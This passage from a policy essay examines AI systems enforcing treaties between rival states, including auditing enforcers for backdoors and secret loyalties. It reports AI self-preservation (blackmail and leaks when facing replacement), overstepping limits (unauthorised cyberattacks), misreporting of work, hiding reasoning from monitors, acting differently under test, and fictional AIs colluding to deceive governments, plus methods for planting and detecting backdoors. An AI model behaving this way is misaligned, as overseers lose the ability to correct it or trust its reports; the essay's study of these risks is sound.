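Other research found that models could not yet reliably discover hidden gaps in legal frameworks. This is mildly reassuring too, since an agent good at finding loopholes would be harder to bind. But both results come from older models, and such skills are likely to improve.

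A model can give a correct answer by the wrong method. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models about customary international law, which depends on what states do and what they believe the law requires. The models described the proper method and gave plausible answers. When the researchers asked how the models had reached those answers, they found that the models had searched the general literature, including reports by non-profit groups, instead of looking for evidence from states. An agent that did this with a treaty might be right in familiar cases but wrong in a new one.

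The evidence is more worrying when a rule conflicts with a model's other goals. In tests of leading models acting as agents, some resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement or when the company's direction changed, often despite direct commands not to. An AI-guiding treaty would create this kind of conflict on purpose, because the agent would have to refuse a goal that its own government had set. The tests show that a clear written prohibition is sometimes not enough, though they don't show how often agents would breach a treaty.

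Models have learned to please their users even when that means giving worse answers, so an agent might choose facts and readings of the treaty that suit its government. Training can also hide the problem. In one experiment, researchers penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed misbehaviour, and it learned to leave those thoughts out. Some models also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

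Maas and Olasunkanmi wrote in 2025 that agents were probably still too unreliable for direct use in such a scheme. Better legal reasoning would not fix this by itself, because a sufficiently skilled agent could justify a breach so well that human lawyers would miss the flaw. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that governments might not need to understand the agents' reasoning if both sides could test the agents on many cases and accept the results. Such tests would provide good evidence about mistakes, but much weaker evidence about an agent that hides its aims while being tested.

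### Retraining the agent, replacing it or using people

Maas and Olasunkanmi call their mechanism "self-executing", which fairly describes how the agent refuses an official's forbidden order without waiting for an inspector or a court. But the official's government also controls the agent, and can respond to a refusal by retraining it, using another agent or giving the job to people.

Retraining the agent is the most direct way to escape the commitment, and it costs little for anyone who holds the model's weights. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest several checks. Inspectors could compare the weights in a data centre with those of an approved model. They could also measure energy use to detect computing that the agent's written reasoning does not explain. Agents could be required to connect regularly to a certified server, which would compare random samples of their legal judgements with an independent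 agent's or supply the treaty's limits directly.

All of these would require trusted equipment inside the state's data centres, or at least a connection to them. A treaty-following agent would therefore need much the same hardware monitoring as a cap on training. The certified server would also be a tempting target, because someone who took control of it might be able to change the rules for every connected agent.

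A government could keep its approved agents within the treaty and run another that ignores it, in a secret data centre or through a nominally private company. Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that large data centres are hard to hide and that better digital forensics could help trace an agent's actions to a state. Their reply is more convincing for a large number of agents than for a single operation. Running a few copies of a finished agent takes far less computing power than training one, so a small hidden site could be enough to probe a power grid. Maas and Olasunkanmi also leave open how to ensure that each new version of an approved agent keeps to the treaty's limits.

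How soon a rival would notice a breach depends on what the treaty requires. If it required American agents to transfer money or technology, the recipient would see at once that a transfer had not arrived. If it banned cyberattacks, the victim would see an attack but might not be able to prove who was behind it. If it banned using agents to automate AI research on a government's own networks, a breach could go unnoticed for much longer.

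The government could also use human hackers. If the treaty restricted only AI agents, as in the grid example, this would not be a breach. The negotiators could instead ban the attack whoever carries it out, but the agents' refusals would still not stop the humans. However, the government would have to find people willing to do the work and keep quiet about it. It may also have fewer people with the necessary skills as agents take over more of its work.

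Treaty-following agents could therefore restore some of the protection that human officials provide today. They would be most useful to a government that wanted to keep its promise but could not watch all its officials and agents. Like the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, they would be much better at restraining a government's subordinates than at restraining the government itself.

Treaty-following agents would also make some breaches harder to excuse. A government that had retrained its agents or built a secret data centre could not plausibly blame the breach on an AI that exceeded its orders.

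## An AI built jointly by rivals to enforce their agreement

The rivals would design an AI enforcer together, make the treaty its goal and give it enough power to find and punish breaches. A government can retrain a treaty-following agent that it owns, but the enforcer would belong to neither side, and neither could dismiss it. It would therefore provide the third-party enforcement that Fearon's gunslingers lack.

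Nobody has built an AI like this, and today's training methods are too unreliable to produce one. The arguments for it so far are about what may become possible, and the best-known accounts of how it might go are fiction.

### Why a digital enforcer could keep the same goal

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine how long an institution run by AI could pursue the same goals. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself. They say little about how likely anyone is to try to create one.

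They discuss agreements between rivals only briefly and call the idea speculative. Countries that disagreed could design AI systems whose goals were a compromise between their interests, then give those systems the military means to enforce that compromise. Human officials are less suited to this because they have their own interests, and their successors may want something else.

A computer can protect a stored goal by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. If each copy of a digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted between checks, the majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in 100 million. This assumes that the copies fail independently, but a fire that destroyed the computer would destroy every copy in it. The institution would therefore keep copies in many places, so that only a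 worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

An enforcer's behaviour may change even if the original system is stored perfectly, because the enforcer has to learn about new weapons and new ways of cheating, and what it learns may change how it understands its goal. Finnveden and colleagues suggest regularly resetting working systems to a tested state and having less experienced copies supervise those that have learned the most. For a hard case, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original system, explain the facts to them in different orders and see whether they agree.

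If someone invents a weapon in 2060 that a treaty signed in 2030 does not mention, a fresh copy of the enforcer could decide whether the treaty covers it, much as the original would have. But the copy would first need to learn 30 years of military and political history, and whoever summarised that history could influence the ruling. Finnveden and colleagues are confident that a goal can be stored accurately but less sure that this kind of drift in its interpretation can be prevented, because they cannot rule out every cause.

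An enforcer might not need perfect alignment. If its job were to prevent the use of weapons of mass destruction, it would have to stop every flagrant breach and mostly leave ordinary life alone, but it could decide some borderline cases differently from how its designers would. It also would not have to be the best possible AI if it could stop anyone from building a better one. That would avoid the succession problem, but the states would sacrifice a lot by giving up more capable AI for as long as the treaty lasted.

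The enforcer might have to watch people as well as machines. Finnveden and colleagues note that renting hardware with perhaps as much computing power as a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, having an AI constantly observe each of 50,000 AI researchers would cost about $4.4 billion a year. Two large states could easily afford this, but the researchers might object to being watched all the time.

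### Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which a research group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a fictional account of the arrival of superintelligence. In one of its two endings, the United States keeps racing ahead. An American AI called Agent-5 has aims its developers did not intend and has taken control of the systems meant to monitor it. The leading Chinese AI, which also has unintended aims, realises what Agent-5 is doing, and the two secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each then persuades its own country's military that the other country is preparing terrifying weapons, and both countries rush to arm.

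In 2029 the two governments agree to stop and, at their AIs' suggestion, to replace both AIs with a new system called Consensus-1, meant to make America, China and everyone else flourish. The American and Chinese AIs design it together, along with its hardware. While international monitors watch, the United States ceremonially replaces the chips that ran Agent-5, and China does something similar. But the AIs have instead given Consensus-1 a compromise between their own aims. It spends months expanding its factories and robots, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

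Like inspectors under an ordinary arms treaty, the monitors confirm that the old chips are gone, but only the AIs can identify the new system's goals. Officials rely on the AIs because their advice has been excellent and the disasters predicted earlier did not happen. After the deal, people grow more confident with each week that passes without incident, although an untrustworthy enforcer that could wait would also behave well at first.

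An appendix to the scenario presents the mechanism as a serious proposal for a world that has solved alignment. Developers who could make a superintelligence follow their instructions could also make it follow a treaty. The remaining difficulty is the changeover, since either state might break the deal halfway through. In the appendix's example, a state that broke the deal after replacing 30 per cent of its AI infrastructure would have to fight that 30 per cent, which would now serve the treaty, as well as everything its rival has.

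This reasoning works well for equals. If each state has 100 units of computing power, one that cheats after replacing 30 per cent of its chips has 70 units against 130. But if the leading state has 400 units and its rival has 100, the leader would still have 280 units against 220 after replacing 30 per cent, and would keep the larger share until it had replaced 37.5 per cent. The stronger state should therefore go first, replacing perhaps 40 per cent of its chips before the weaker state replaces any. Even then, computing power is only a rough measure of military strength, and the weaker state would have to believe that the new chips would work in its favour if the leader cheated.

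*AI 2027* assumes that both states could easily hide some data centres. But once the enforcer ran most of a state's infrastructure, that state's own systems would help look for hidden ones. This could work much better than foreign inspection, because the enforcer might already manage the state's electricity supply and equipment orders.

### A second scenario with a slower changeover

In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the same group, three AIs negotiate. Elara-3 mostly does what the United States wants. Agent-4 has escaped from its American developer, and more than a dozen governments now use it. Deep-2 advises China, but like Agent-4 it has aims of its own. After an Iranian drone attack on an American company's data centre brings the world close to war, the AIs agree to build a version of Consensus-1 that will enforce two deals:

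| | Public treaty | Secret agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI arms control | Ownership of space |
| Terms | AI development stops, then resumes under a "speed limit" | Deep-2 gets 50 per cent, Agent-4 gets 25 per cent, and Elara-3 manages 25 per cent for the United States and its allies |
| Who knows | Everyone | The three AIs and the highest levels of the US government |

Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and factories need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90 per cent of AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can use them for training. Intelligence agencies try to keep undeclared compute below 5 per cent of the original total. But 5 per cent would be about half the amount still running legally, and its owners could leave their cables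 connected. Cheating would therefore be unusually valuable during the months before Consensus-1 was ready.

The first new chips arrive in the spring, and by the end of the year Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips. It keeps both deals. In the following decades, Elara-3 helps to overthrow the Chinese government, whose leaders discover too late that Deep-2 had bargained away their interests.

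According to the commentary published with the scenario, many leaders trust Consensus-1 because they think the treaty is much narrower than it is, because far more intelligent AIs deceive them, and because they see few alternatives to war. The AIs have a better reason to trust it because they designed it, but even they are not completely sure it will keep their agreement.

Neither story is evidence that states would build an enforcer or that it would betray them. *AI 2027* compares guessing the strategy of such AIs to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. In a note, Eli Lifland and his co-authors say they hope the events they describe never happen. The second scenario borrowed Consensus-1 from the first, so the two are not independent. According to its commentary, the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war, but a deal that holds was easier to write about.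 Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped shape the plot, found it a bit too fast and too optimistic, although he says similar events often occur in the group's role-playing exercises.

### Would rivals settle?

The argument that AI will lead rivals to settle their conflicts for good has four premises:

1. War is wasteful, so there is almost always a settlement that both sides would prefer.
2. Rivals miss such settlements because nobody can enforce them or safely check the secrets each side would have to reveal.
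3. AI can do both jobs.
4. Leaders will trust AI enough to let it.

If all four are true, rivals should settle unless one first gets so far ahead that it doesn't need to bargain. They should also want a permanent settlement, because each would rather give up its weapons for good than face another challenge later.

War is wasteful, as Fearon argued, so two states may be able to settle even when they want something they cannot divide. They could hold a lottery weighted by each side's chance of winning a war. If those chances were 70 and 30 per cent, the states could draw lots for an intact city instead of fighting over a ruined one, and the jointly built AI would make the loser accept the result. This fails only if a government values its rival's suffering for its own sake, because then the destruction is part of what it wants.

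States have created authorities above themselves before. The American states gave a federal government military power over them, and European countries handed some of their powers to the European Union. But the American states fought a civil war after some of them tried to leave. The European Union has no army of its own and allows members to leave, as Britain did. Neither case involved hostile nuclear powers giving up control of their weapons.

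Whether AI could do the job is much less certain. One state might plant a hidden flaw in the jointly built system, and any tool for finding such a flaw would need checking too. A common reply is that rivals need only enough assurance to make the deal better than the alternative. In the earlier example, a rival that would lose 30 from war and 100 from subjugation could accept up to a 30 per cent chance that the enforcer secretly served the other side. But a faulty enforcer might destroy both countries, and if the rival put that loss at 1,000, it could accept only a 3 per cent chance of such destruction.

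Leaders may well come to trust AI. As armies and economies become more automated, governments will depend on AI systems for vital work, and those systems may negotiate the settlement and recommend it. In the scenario *AI 2027*, governments trust their AIs for these reasons, which allows the AIs to deceive them. Leaders would need evidence about the enforcer that did not come only from the AIs that designed it.

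They may also run out of time. As the stakes rise, a government unsure of winning may find the uncertainty intolerable and attack before it has any reason to trust an enforcer. Fast progress in AI pushes states to negotiate, but it also causes the sudden jumps in power that make preventive war more likely. The argument holds only if AI improves enforcement faster than it increases the danger, and nobody has shown that it will. If new chips took a year to make, as in the second scenario, the declining state in the example based on Powell's model would have to wait through the year in which its rival overtook it.

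Rivals could begin with small agreements and extend them as they gained confidence, which seems more realistic than a single grand bargain. But until the agreements covered the weapons and AI systems each side feared most, the reason for a preventive attack would remain.

### What a permanent settlement would fix

A perfect enforcer would preserve whatever bargain the states made when they signed. In the same example, the declining state keeps 66 of the 100 units of yearly income if it signs before its rival's rise and at most 44 if it signs afterwards. A permanent enforcer would keep that difference in place, so both sides would have a strong reason to build up power before signing. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, Deep-2 gets twice as much of space as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of a more powerful government. Countries without advanced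 AI would probably have little influence over the terms.

The settlement might also serve leaders at their peoples' expense. An appendix to *AI 2027* describes how a president or company head could order AIs to make the next generation of AIs personally loyal to them. Leaders with such AIs could negotiate a treaty whose enforcer protects their own positions. Even an innocuous promise to protect "both governments" might lead the enforcer to help suppress a revolution. The promise would be highly credible between the two leaders, and their citizens would have no way to end it.

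An enforcer that resisted retraining by one government might also stop both of them from correcting negotiators' mistakes, such as a badly written clause or a goal that was wrong from the start. Finnveden and colleagues warn that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe. They suggest that an institution might instead accept changes only from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

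### Limited powers, expiry dates and joint amendment

The states could reduce these dangers by limiting the enforcer's power. Suppose that one state has a military strength of 60 and the other has 30. An enforcer acting alone would need more than 60 to defeat the stronger state. If it fought alongside the weaker state, it would need only a little more than 30, and it could not overpower both states together. But the weaker state would have to be willing and able to fight. The stronger state might also become too strong for the enforcer to stop. If the stronger state's strength doubled to 120 while its rival's stayed at 30, the enforcer would need more than 90, which exceeds the original strength of both states combined.

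An expiry date would limit the harm from a bad bargain. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could begin with enough stability to last a few decades and become more permanent as its founders grew surer of what they wanted. But with a fixed end date, both sides know when the protection will stop, and a state that expects to be at its rival's mercy the next day may attack before then. Renewing the treaty automatically unless both sides objected would remove the deadline, but a state trapped in a bad bargain could no longer rely on the treaty ending.

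The enforcer could also accept amendments that both governments approved. Neither government could then release itself from the agreement alone, but a state that had grown much richer might use economic pressure to get the other's consent. The enforcer would have to decide whether that consent was genuine, and who could give it after a coup. A two-year delay before any amendment took effect would give a government time to withdraw consent it had given under pressure. The delay would also leave a dangerous mistake in place for two years, and because both governments must approve any amendment, a state that benefited from the mistake could block its correction.

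Joint consent does not protect anyone outside the two governments, because the governments could agree to use the enforcer against a third country or their own citizens. Requiring approval from other states or elected parliaments would make this harder, but each additional approval would also make emergency repairs to the enforcer harder.

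## How a rival could check an AI enforcer before relying on it

A state that gives power to a jointly built enforcer has to rule out two faults. The enforcer may have a secret loyalty, meaning it serves the other side while appearing to work normally. Or it may be loyal to neither side, because its training gave it a goal that nobody intended. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the enforcer, Consensus-1, betrays both governments.

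If one state has planted a secret loyalty in the AI, its experts know about it and will try to hide it from inspectors. If the AI has acquired a goal by accident, neither state knows about it and both want to find it, so they can share their tests and suspicions. But a procedure that stops either state from tampering will not prevent accidental goals, because honest engineers can produce them without meaning to.

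An enforcer that behaves well in tests may still have a hidden trigger or a goal of its own. For example, one state might train it to ignore missile launches after receiving a message with ten particular words in a particular order. If the state picked the words at random from a list of 2,000, there would be about 10³³ possible phrases. A rival that tried a billion every second would need about two million times the age of the universe to try them all. An enforcer with a goal of its own would not need a trigger. It could behave well until nobody could remove it, and today's models can sometimes recognise a test.

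### Back doors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that testing cannot detect some back doors. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program that approves or refuses loans. The program is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, such as to the last digits of the loan amount. A state with a similar key to an AI enforcer might alter a few pixels in a satellite image so that the enforcer mistook a missile site for a farm.

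One kind of back door works on any model and uses digital signatures, the technique that chips would use to sign statements about their work. There is a proof that, without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the rigged model and the original give different answers. The proof covers testers who can only put questions to the model, not those who can look inside it. The back door can also survive further training.

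The other kind of backdoor is hidden even from inspectors who have all the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data but rigs the procedure's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model built on randomly chosen features. Their proof does not cover today's large language models, which are much more complicated.

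Both results assume that inspectors have realistic computing power and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. They show that no test can guarantee that an arbitrary model has no back door. They leave open whether someone could hide a back door this well in an enforcer built like today's AI agents.

A more ordinary attack adds misleading examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that back doors planted only through the labels on such examples cannot have this kind of protection. An inspector can learn the trigger using the same training procedure that taught the model to recognise it, given the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used.

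This would help a state that had captured examples of the trigger or received them from a defector. It is much less useful before the states rely on the enforcer, because an inspector with no examples has nothing to learn from. Kaneko's result also does not apply to back doors that someone plants through the random numbers or writes directly into the weights.

### What auditors have found

Experiments give a better idea of how often inspectors succeed. In a 2025 exercise at the AI company Anthropic, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams with different levels of access to find it. The model had learned to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. That is encouraging, but the exercise tested only one model, which was not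 designed by a hostile government.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and taught them not to confess. One of the behaviours was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used a second AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. A tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest lowered the rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because models then admitted to faults they did not have.

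The training method made a large difference to the success rate. For the hardest group of models, the average was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. A state planting a loyalty would presumably use the method that was hardest to detect. It would also face better investigators than the one in the study, since Sheshadri and colleagues used a small AI model as the investigator and kept its investigations short. But they warn that the models they tested may be easier to audit than ones whose faults developed less directly.

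Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied a case closer to what a rival would fear. They trained models of three sizes to favour a particular politician. When a user held extreme views that would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. They did this in about 70 per cent of such conversations and almost never for a different politician. In all other conversations they behaved like normal assistants.

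Auditors who could only question the models, without seeing the weights or training data, tried five techniques. None worked unless the auditors knew which politician to ask about, even when they knew what triggered the behaviour. When they knew the politician, the techniques worked in at most 17 per cent of attempts on the three main models, and often not at all.

A rival state is better placed than most auditors because it already knows whom to suspect. It can also make thousands of attempts, so a success rate of a few per cent might be enough if honest models rarely give the same answers. In these tests, untrained models never gave them. But when an automated auditor knew both the politician and the trigger, the smallest untrained model seemed loyal in 70 per cent of conversations. A rival that searched this hard might accuse an honest enforcer.

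### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In all these experiments, somebody had planted the fault and knew what it was. The problems developers find in their own models are better evidence about unintended faults. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

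Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within limits (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*).

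An AI enforcer would have to keep investigating when a state obstructed it, without breaking into networks that the treaty had put off limits. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cyber operations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that the institute tested the model without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and that the model may have realised it was in a simulation.

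OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, but OpenAI still had to investigate what had gone wrong, even though it had the weights, the training data and the engineers who built the model. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's own assessment that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. An enforcer with this flaw could report that a site was clean without mentioning that the host had locked half the rooms.

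### Four ways for rivals to check

Rivals would have to do at least as well as OpenAI without trusting each other. They could use any of four methods, or combine them:

| Method | What it can prove | What it exposes | Who could still cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the weights | Inspectors' tools found no fault in this version | The whole model | The state that trained it, or an inspector who copies it |
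| Training the enforcer together | The model came from the agreed code, data and random numbers | The model and the training methods | Whoever supplied the data or wrote the code |
| Having each side's AI audit it | Neither side's AI reported a fault | The model and each side's auditing skills | A state with much better AI, or the auditing AIs themselves |
| Using two enforcers that must agree | Nothing about either enforcer | Very little | Either state, by having its enforcer deny a breach |

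#### Inspecting the weights

Inspectors can record the model's internal activity and train a simple program, called a probe, to recognise the patterns that accompany deception. Lamerton and Roger note that probes have detected back doors in earlier experiments, but nobody knows whether they would work on a model trained to evade them. In the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, tools that used the model's internal activity did worse than the best questioning tools.

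Signed statements from the chips could show that the inspected model is the one in use. But every update would require a new inspection, so an enforcer that needed frequent repairs would often be out of date or unchecked.

#### Training the enforcer together

The states could prevent some kinds of tampering by controlling every step of training:

1. They agree on the code and data, and each keeps a digital fingerprint of both. Any later change would produce a different fingerprint.
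2. They choose the random numbers together. Each state picks a secret number and sends the other its fingerprint. Then both reveal their numbers and add them. Neither state can pick its number after seeing the other's, so the total is unpredictable if at least one of them chose honestly.
3. Each state trains the model on its own computers and saves a copy at regular intervals.
4. They compare the copies. If two copies differ, the states can find the step at which the results diverged.

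The second step would defeat the attack in which a trainer rigs the random numbers, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a remedy of this kind. The fourth step is harder than it sounds because chips round their results, and thousands of chips working together may add numbers in a different order each time, so even two runs without tampering can differ slightly. The states could force every chip to work in a fixed order, which would slow training, or they could tolerate small differences, which might hide a deliberate change.

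If one state trained the model, the other would have to repeat all of the training to be sure of catching any tampering, because one change to the weights might be enough to plant a back door. Repeating a random sample would take less computing, but if the states divided the training into 1,000 parts and the second state repeated 50, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of catching a change to a single part.

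The agreed data could also be poisoned. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a back door in models with up to 13 billion weights. If a billion documents included those 250, a random sample of a million would have only a 22 per cent chance of containing even one. The states would therefore need AI systems to read all the data. Public web pages would also be a risk, because either state could have planted documents there years before the negotiations.

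Lamerton and Roger had an AI system rate samples of training conversations for signs of trouble. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven that got the worst rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three that got the worst rating was. Rating the conversations worked much better than questioning the finished model, but the poisoned ones openly encouraged extreme acts, and Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker may be able to pass on a behaviour through data that looks harmless. A simple trigger also needs far less data than a broad loyalty. In their experiment, the trigger worked every time after about 900 examples, while the loyalty took the full set of roughly 60,000.

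Joint training does little about accidental goals. If the agreed procedure gives the model a bad goal, two honest runs will both produce it. Joint training also requires the leading state to teach its rival how it trains AI. The states could avoid this by using older, published methods, but the enforcer might then be weaker than the systems it had to police.

#### Having each side's AI audit the enforcer

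Human inspectors might take years to examine an enforcer thoroughly, so each state could give the job to its own AI. But the weaker state's AI might miss a fault that the stronger state's AI had hidden, and the enforcer most needs to restrain the stronger state. Either state could also have its AI report a false fault to delay the agreement, so the states could require any accusation to include evidence that the other side can reproduce.

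The auditing AIs may have their own aims and collude to approve an enforcer that suits them. Using several unrelated auditors would make this less likely.

Practice audits would show how far to trust an audit that finds no faults. Each state could plant faults in trial models, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, and see how many the other side's auditor found. But each state would have a reason to withhold its best methods for hiding and detecting faults, so the trials could make audits look more or less reliable than they are.

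#### Using two enforcers that must agree

Each state could instead build its own enforcer, and the treaty could allow punishment only if both enforcers found a breach. The states could keep their enforcers' weights secret, and neither would have to trust the other's enforcer, because its own could block an unjustified punishment. But a state that cheated could escape punishment by having its enforcer deny every breach.

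A disagreement could itself trigger a consequence, such as requiring both states to stop training new AI models until people had examined the evidence. A false accusation or denial would then delay the state that made it as well as its rival. But a state that was falling behind might welcome the pause and keep provoking disagreements.

This arrangement also gives some protection against accidental goals. If each enforcer had a 5 per cent chance of a fault that would make it demand an unjustified attack, and the faults were independent, the chance that both had one would be 1 in 400. But both states would probably rely on much of the same published research and data, so their enforcers could share a flaw. Two enforcers with aims of their own could also make a deal with each other, as the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027*.

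### Full inspection hands over the model

Thorough inspection gives a rival everything it needs to copy the enforcer. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would fit on a pocket-sized drive. If the leading state had built the enforcer from its best model, the rival would gain much of the leading state's technology. Either state could also retrain a copy to ignore the treaty and use it as a weapon.

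Giving a rival a copy of the enforcer is dangerous even if it contains no secret technology. The rival could test thousands of cheating plans on the copy until it found one that the copy didn't detect, then use that plan against the real enforcer. Even an enforcer that applies the agreement fairly might therefore become less reliable after both sides have inspected it.

Companies that let in outside inspectors face a milder version of this problem. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would assess its models and safeguards. The assessors can see saved versions of models, source code and training data when an assessment needs them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes safeguards including a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, conflict-of-interest disclosures and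 cooling-off periods. OpenAI can sue an assessor who breaks a contract, but a state would find it much harder to stop a rival's inspector from describing at home what they had learned.

The states could keep the model on a sealed computer and limit inspectors' tests to yes-or-no answers, as information barriers do in warhead inspections. A million such answers would reveal at most a million bits, far too few to copy the trillion-weight model, whose weights take up 8 trillion bits. Inspectors would still need to know that the computer was running the real enforcer, and the host would need to know that the tests could not secretly send out more information.

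Yes-or-no answers also make investigation harder. In the study by Sheshadri and colleagues, the investigator often found a hidden behaviour by noticing something odd and asking further questions. An inspector who learns only that a test has failed can't do this. The states could allow more detailed answers after a failure, but an inspector could then design tests to fail to get them.

### How much certainty a rival needs

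A rival has to weigh both faults together against the risk of refusing the enforcer. With the earlier losses of 30 from war, 100 from subjugation and 1,000 from an enforcer that destroys both countries, accepting the enforcer is better than war when:

100a + 1,000b ≤ 30

Here a is the chance that the enforcer secretly serves the other side, and b is the chance that it serves neither side and destroys both. If a is 10 per cent, b can be at most 2 per cent.

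A clean audit can lower a, the rival's estimate of the chance that the other side has rigged the enforcer. Suppose that chance starts at 50 per cent. If the audit would find 58 per cent of planted faults, as the best tool did in the study by Sheshadri and colleagues, a clean result lowers it to about 30 per cent. That is just low enough for the rival to rely on the enforcer, if there is no risk of the other fault. If the audit would find only 22 per cent, as with the hardest models, a clean result leaves the chance at about 44 per cent, which is too high.

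A rival with the doubts about American domination that Patell and Guest describe might wait rather than go to war. If it saw a 20 per cent chance of subjugation without any enforcer, its expected loss from waiting would be 20, so its expected loss under the enforcer would have to be below 20 instead of below 30. These doubts therefore make a rival less likely to attack, but they also give it less reason to accept a risky enforcer.

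Showing that b is low enough would be much harder. To be 95 per cent confident that a training method produces a disastrous goal less than 2 per cent of the time, the states would have to train about 150 enforcers without a failure. They would also have to observe each one in conditions that would reveal a bad goal, which could mean giving it real power. Limiting the damage an enforcer could do may be more practical. If the rival's worst possible loss were 100 instead of 1,000, and a were still 10 per cent, the rival could accept a b of up to 20 per cent.

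## Chips and models held hostage: joint custody between rivals

If two governments could not make an AI enforcer safe enough to trust, they could instead give each other the means to punish a breach. Under joint custody, chips or model weights work only while both states consent, or either state can disable them. Each state then has control over something the other badly wants to keep. Rulers once secured treaties in a similar way, by sending their sons to live at a rival's court.

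### What makes a good hostage

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, described the balance of terror in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) as a modern version of exchanging hostages. Each superpower could kill the other's citizens with missiles at any time without first capturing them, so holding a hostage requires only the ability to harm it.

In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea of hostages to companies. A supplier that builds a factory to serve one customer suffers if that customer leaves, so the customer can reassure the supplier by putting up something the customer would lose by leaving. The hostage has to matter to the giver but should not appeal to the holder, who might otherwise find an excuse to keep it. In Williamson's example, a king who loves his two daughters equally and has to send one as a hostage should send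 the ugly one.

AI chips held as hostages are valuable to the holder as well as the giver. Suppose, with invented figures, that American chips on Chinese soil are worth 80 to the United States and 60 to China. China could accuse the United States of cheating, keep the chips and gain 60. If China could only destroy the chips, it would gain no computing power, but it might still value the damage to a rival at 20. A trading partner would normally have no such motive. Exchanging hostages can remove this temptation, because China would leave the American chips alone if it stood to lose chips of its own worth more than 20.

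### Plan A

The most detailed proposal of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, known as Plan A, from the group that wrote *AI 2027*. It came out in July 2026 and takes the form of a story, but the group offers it as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, gave its four principles in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

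1. Buy time by banning intelligence explosions, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next.
2. Make companies publish how they train their models, while keeping customers' conversations private.
3. Let companies in several countries catch up, so that nobody has a monopoly on powerful AI.
4. Make the progress reversible, by destroying the computing power built after the deal if the deal breaks down.

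The fourth principle deals with a danger that the others create. The states would keep building chips during the slowdown, so a race after the deal collapsed would go much faster than one today. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research organisation, the chips are the tinder. It takes its figures from the AI Futures Project, which expects compute to grow about 100-fold by 2033 and 100-fold again by 2040. Each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster:

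| When the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | About 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 14 hours |

Software adds to the danger. Companies would publish new algorithms and the member states would ban the most dangerous ones, so a cheater could start using all the banned algorithms at once.

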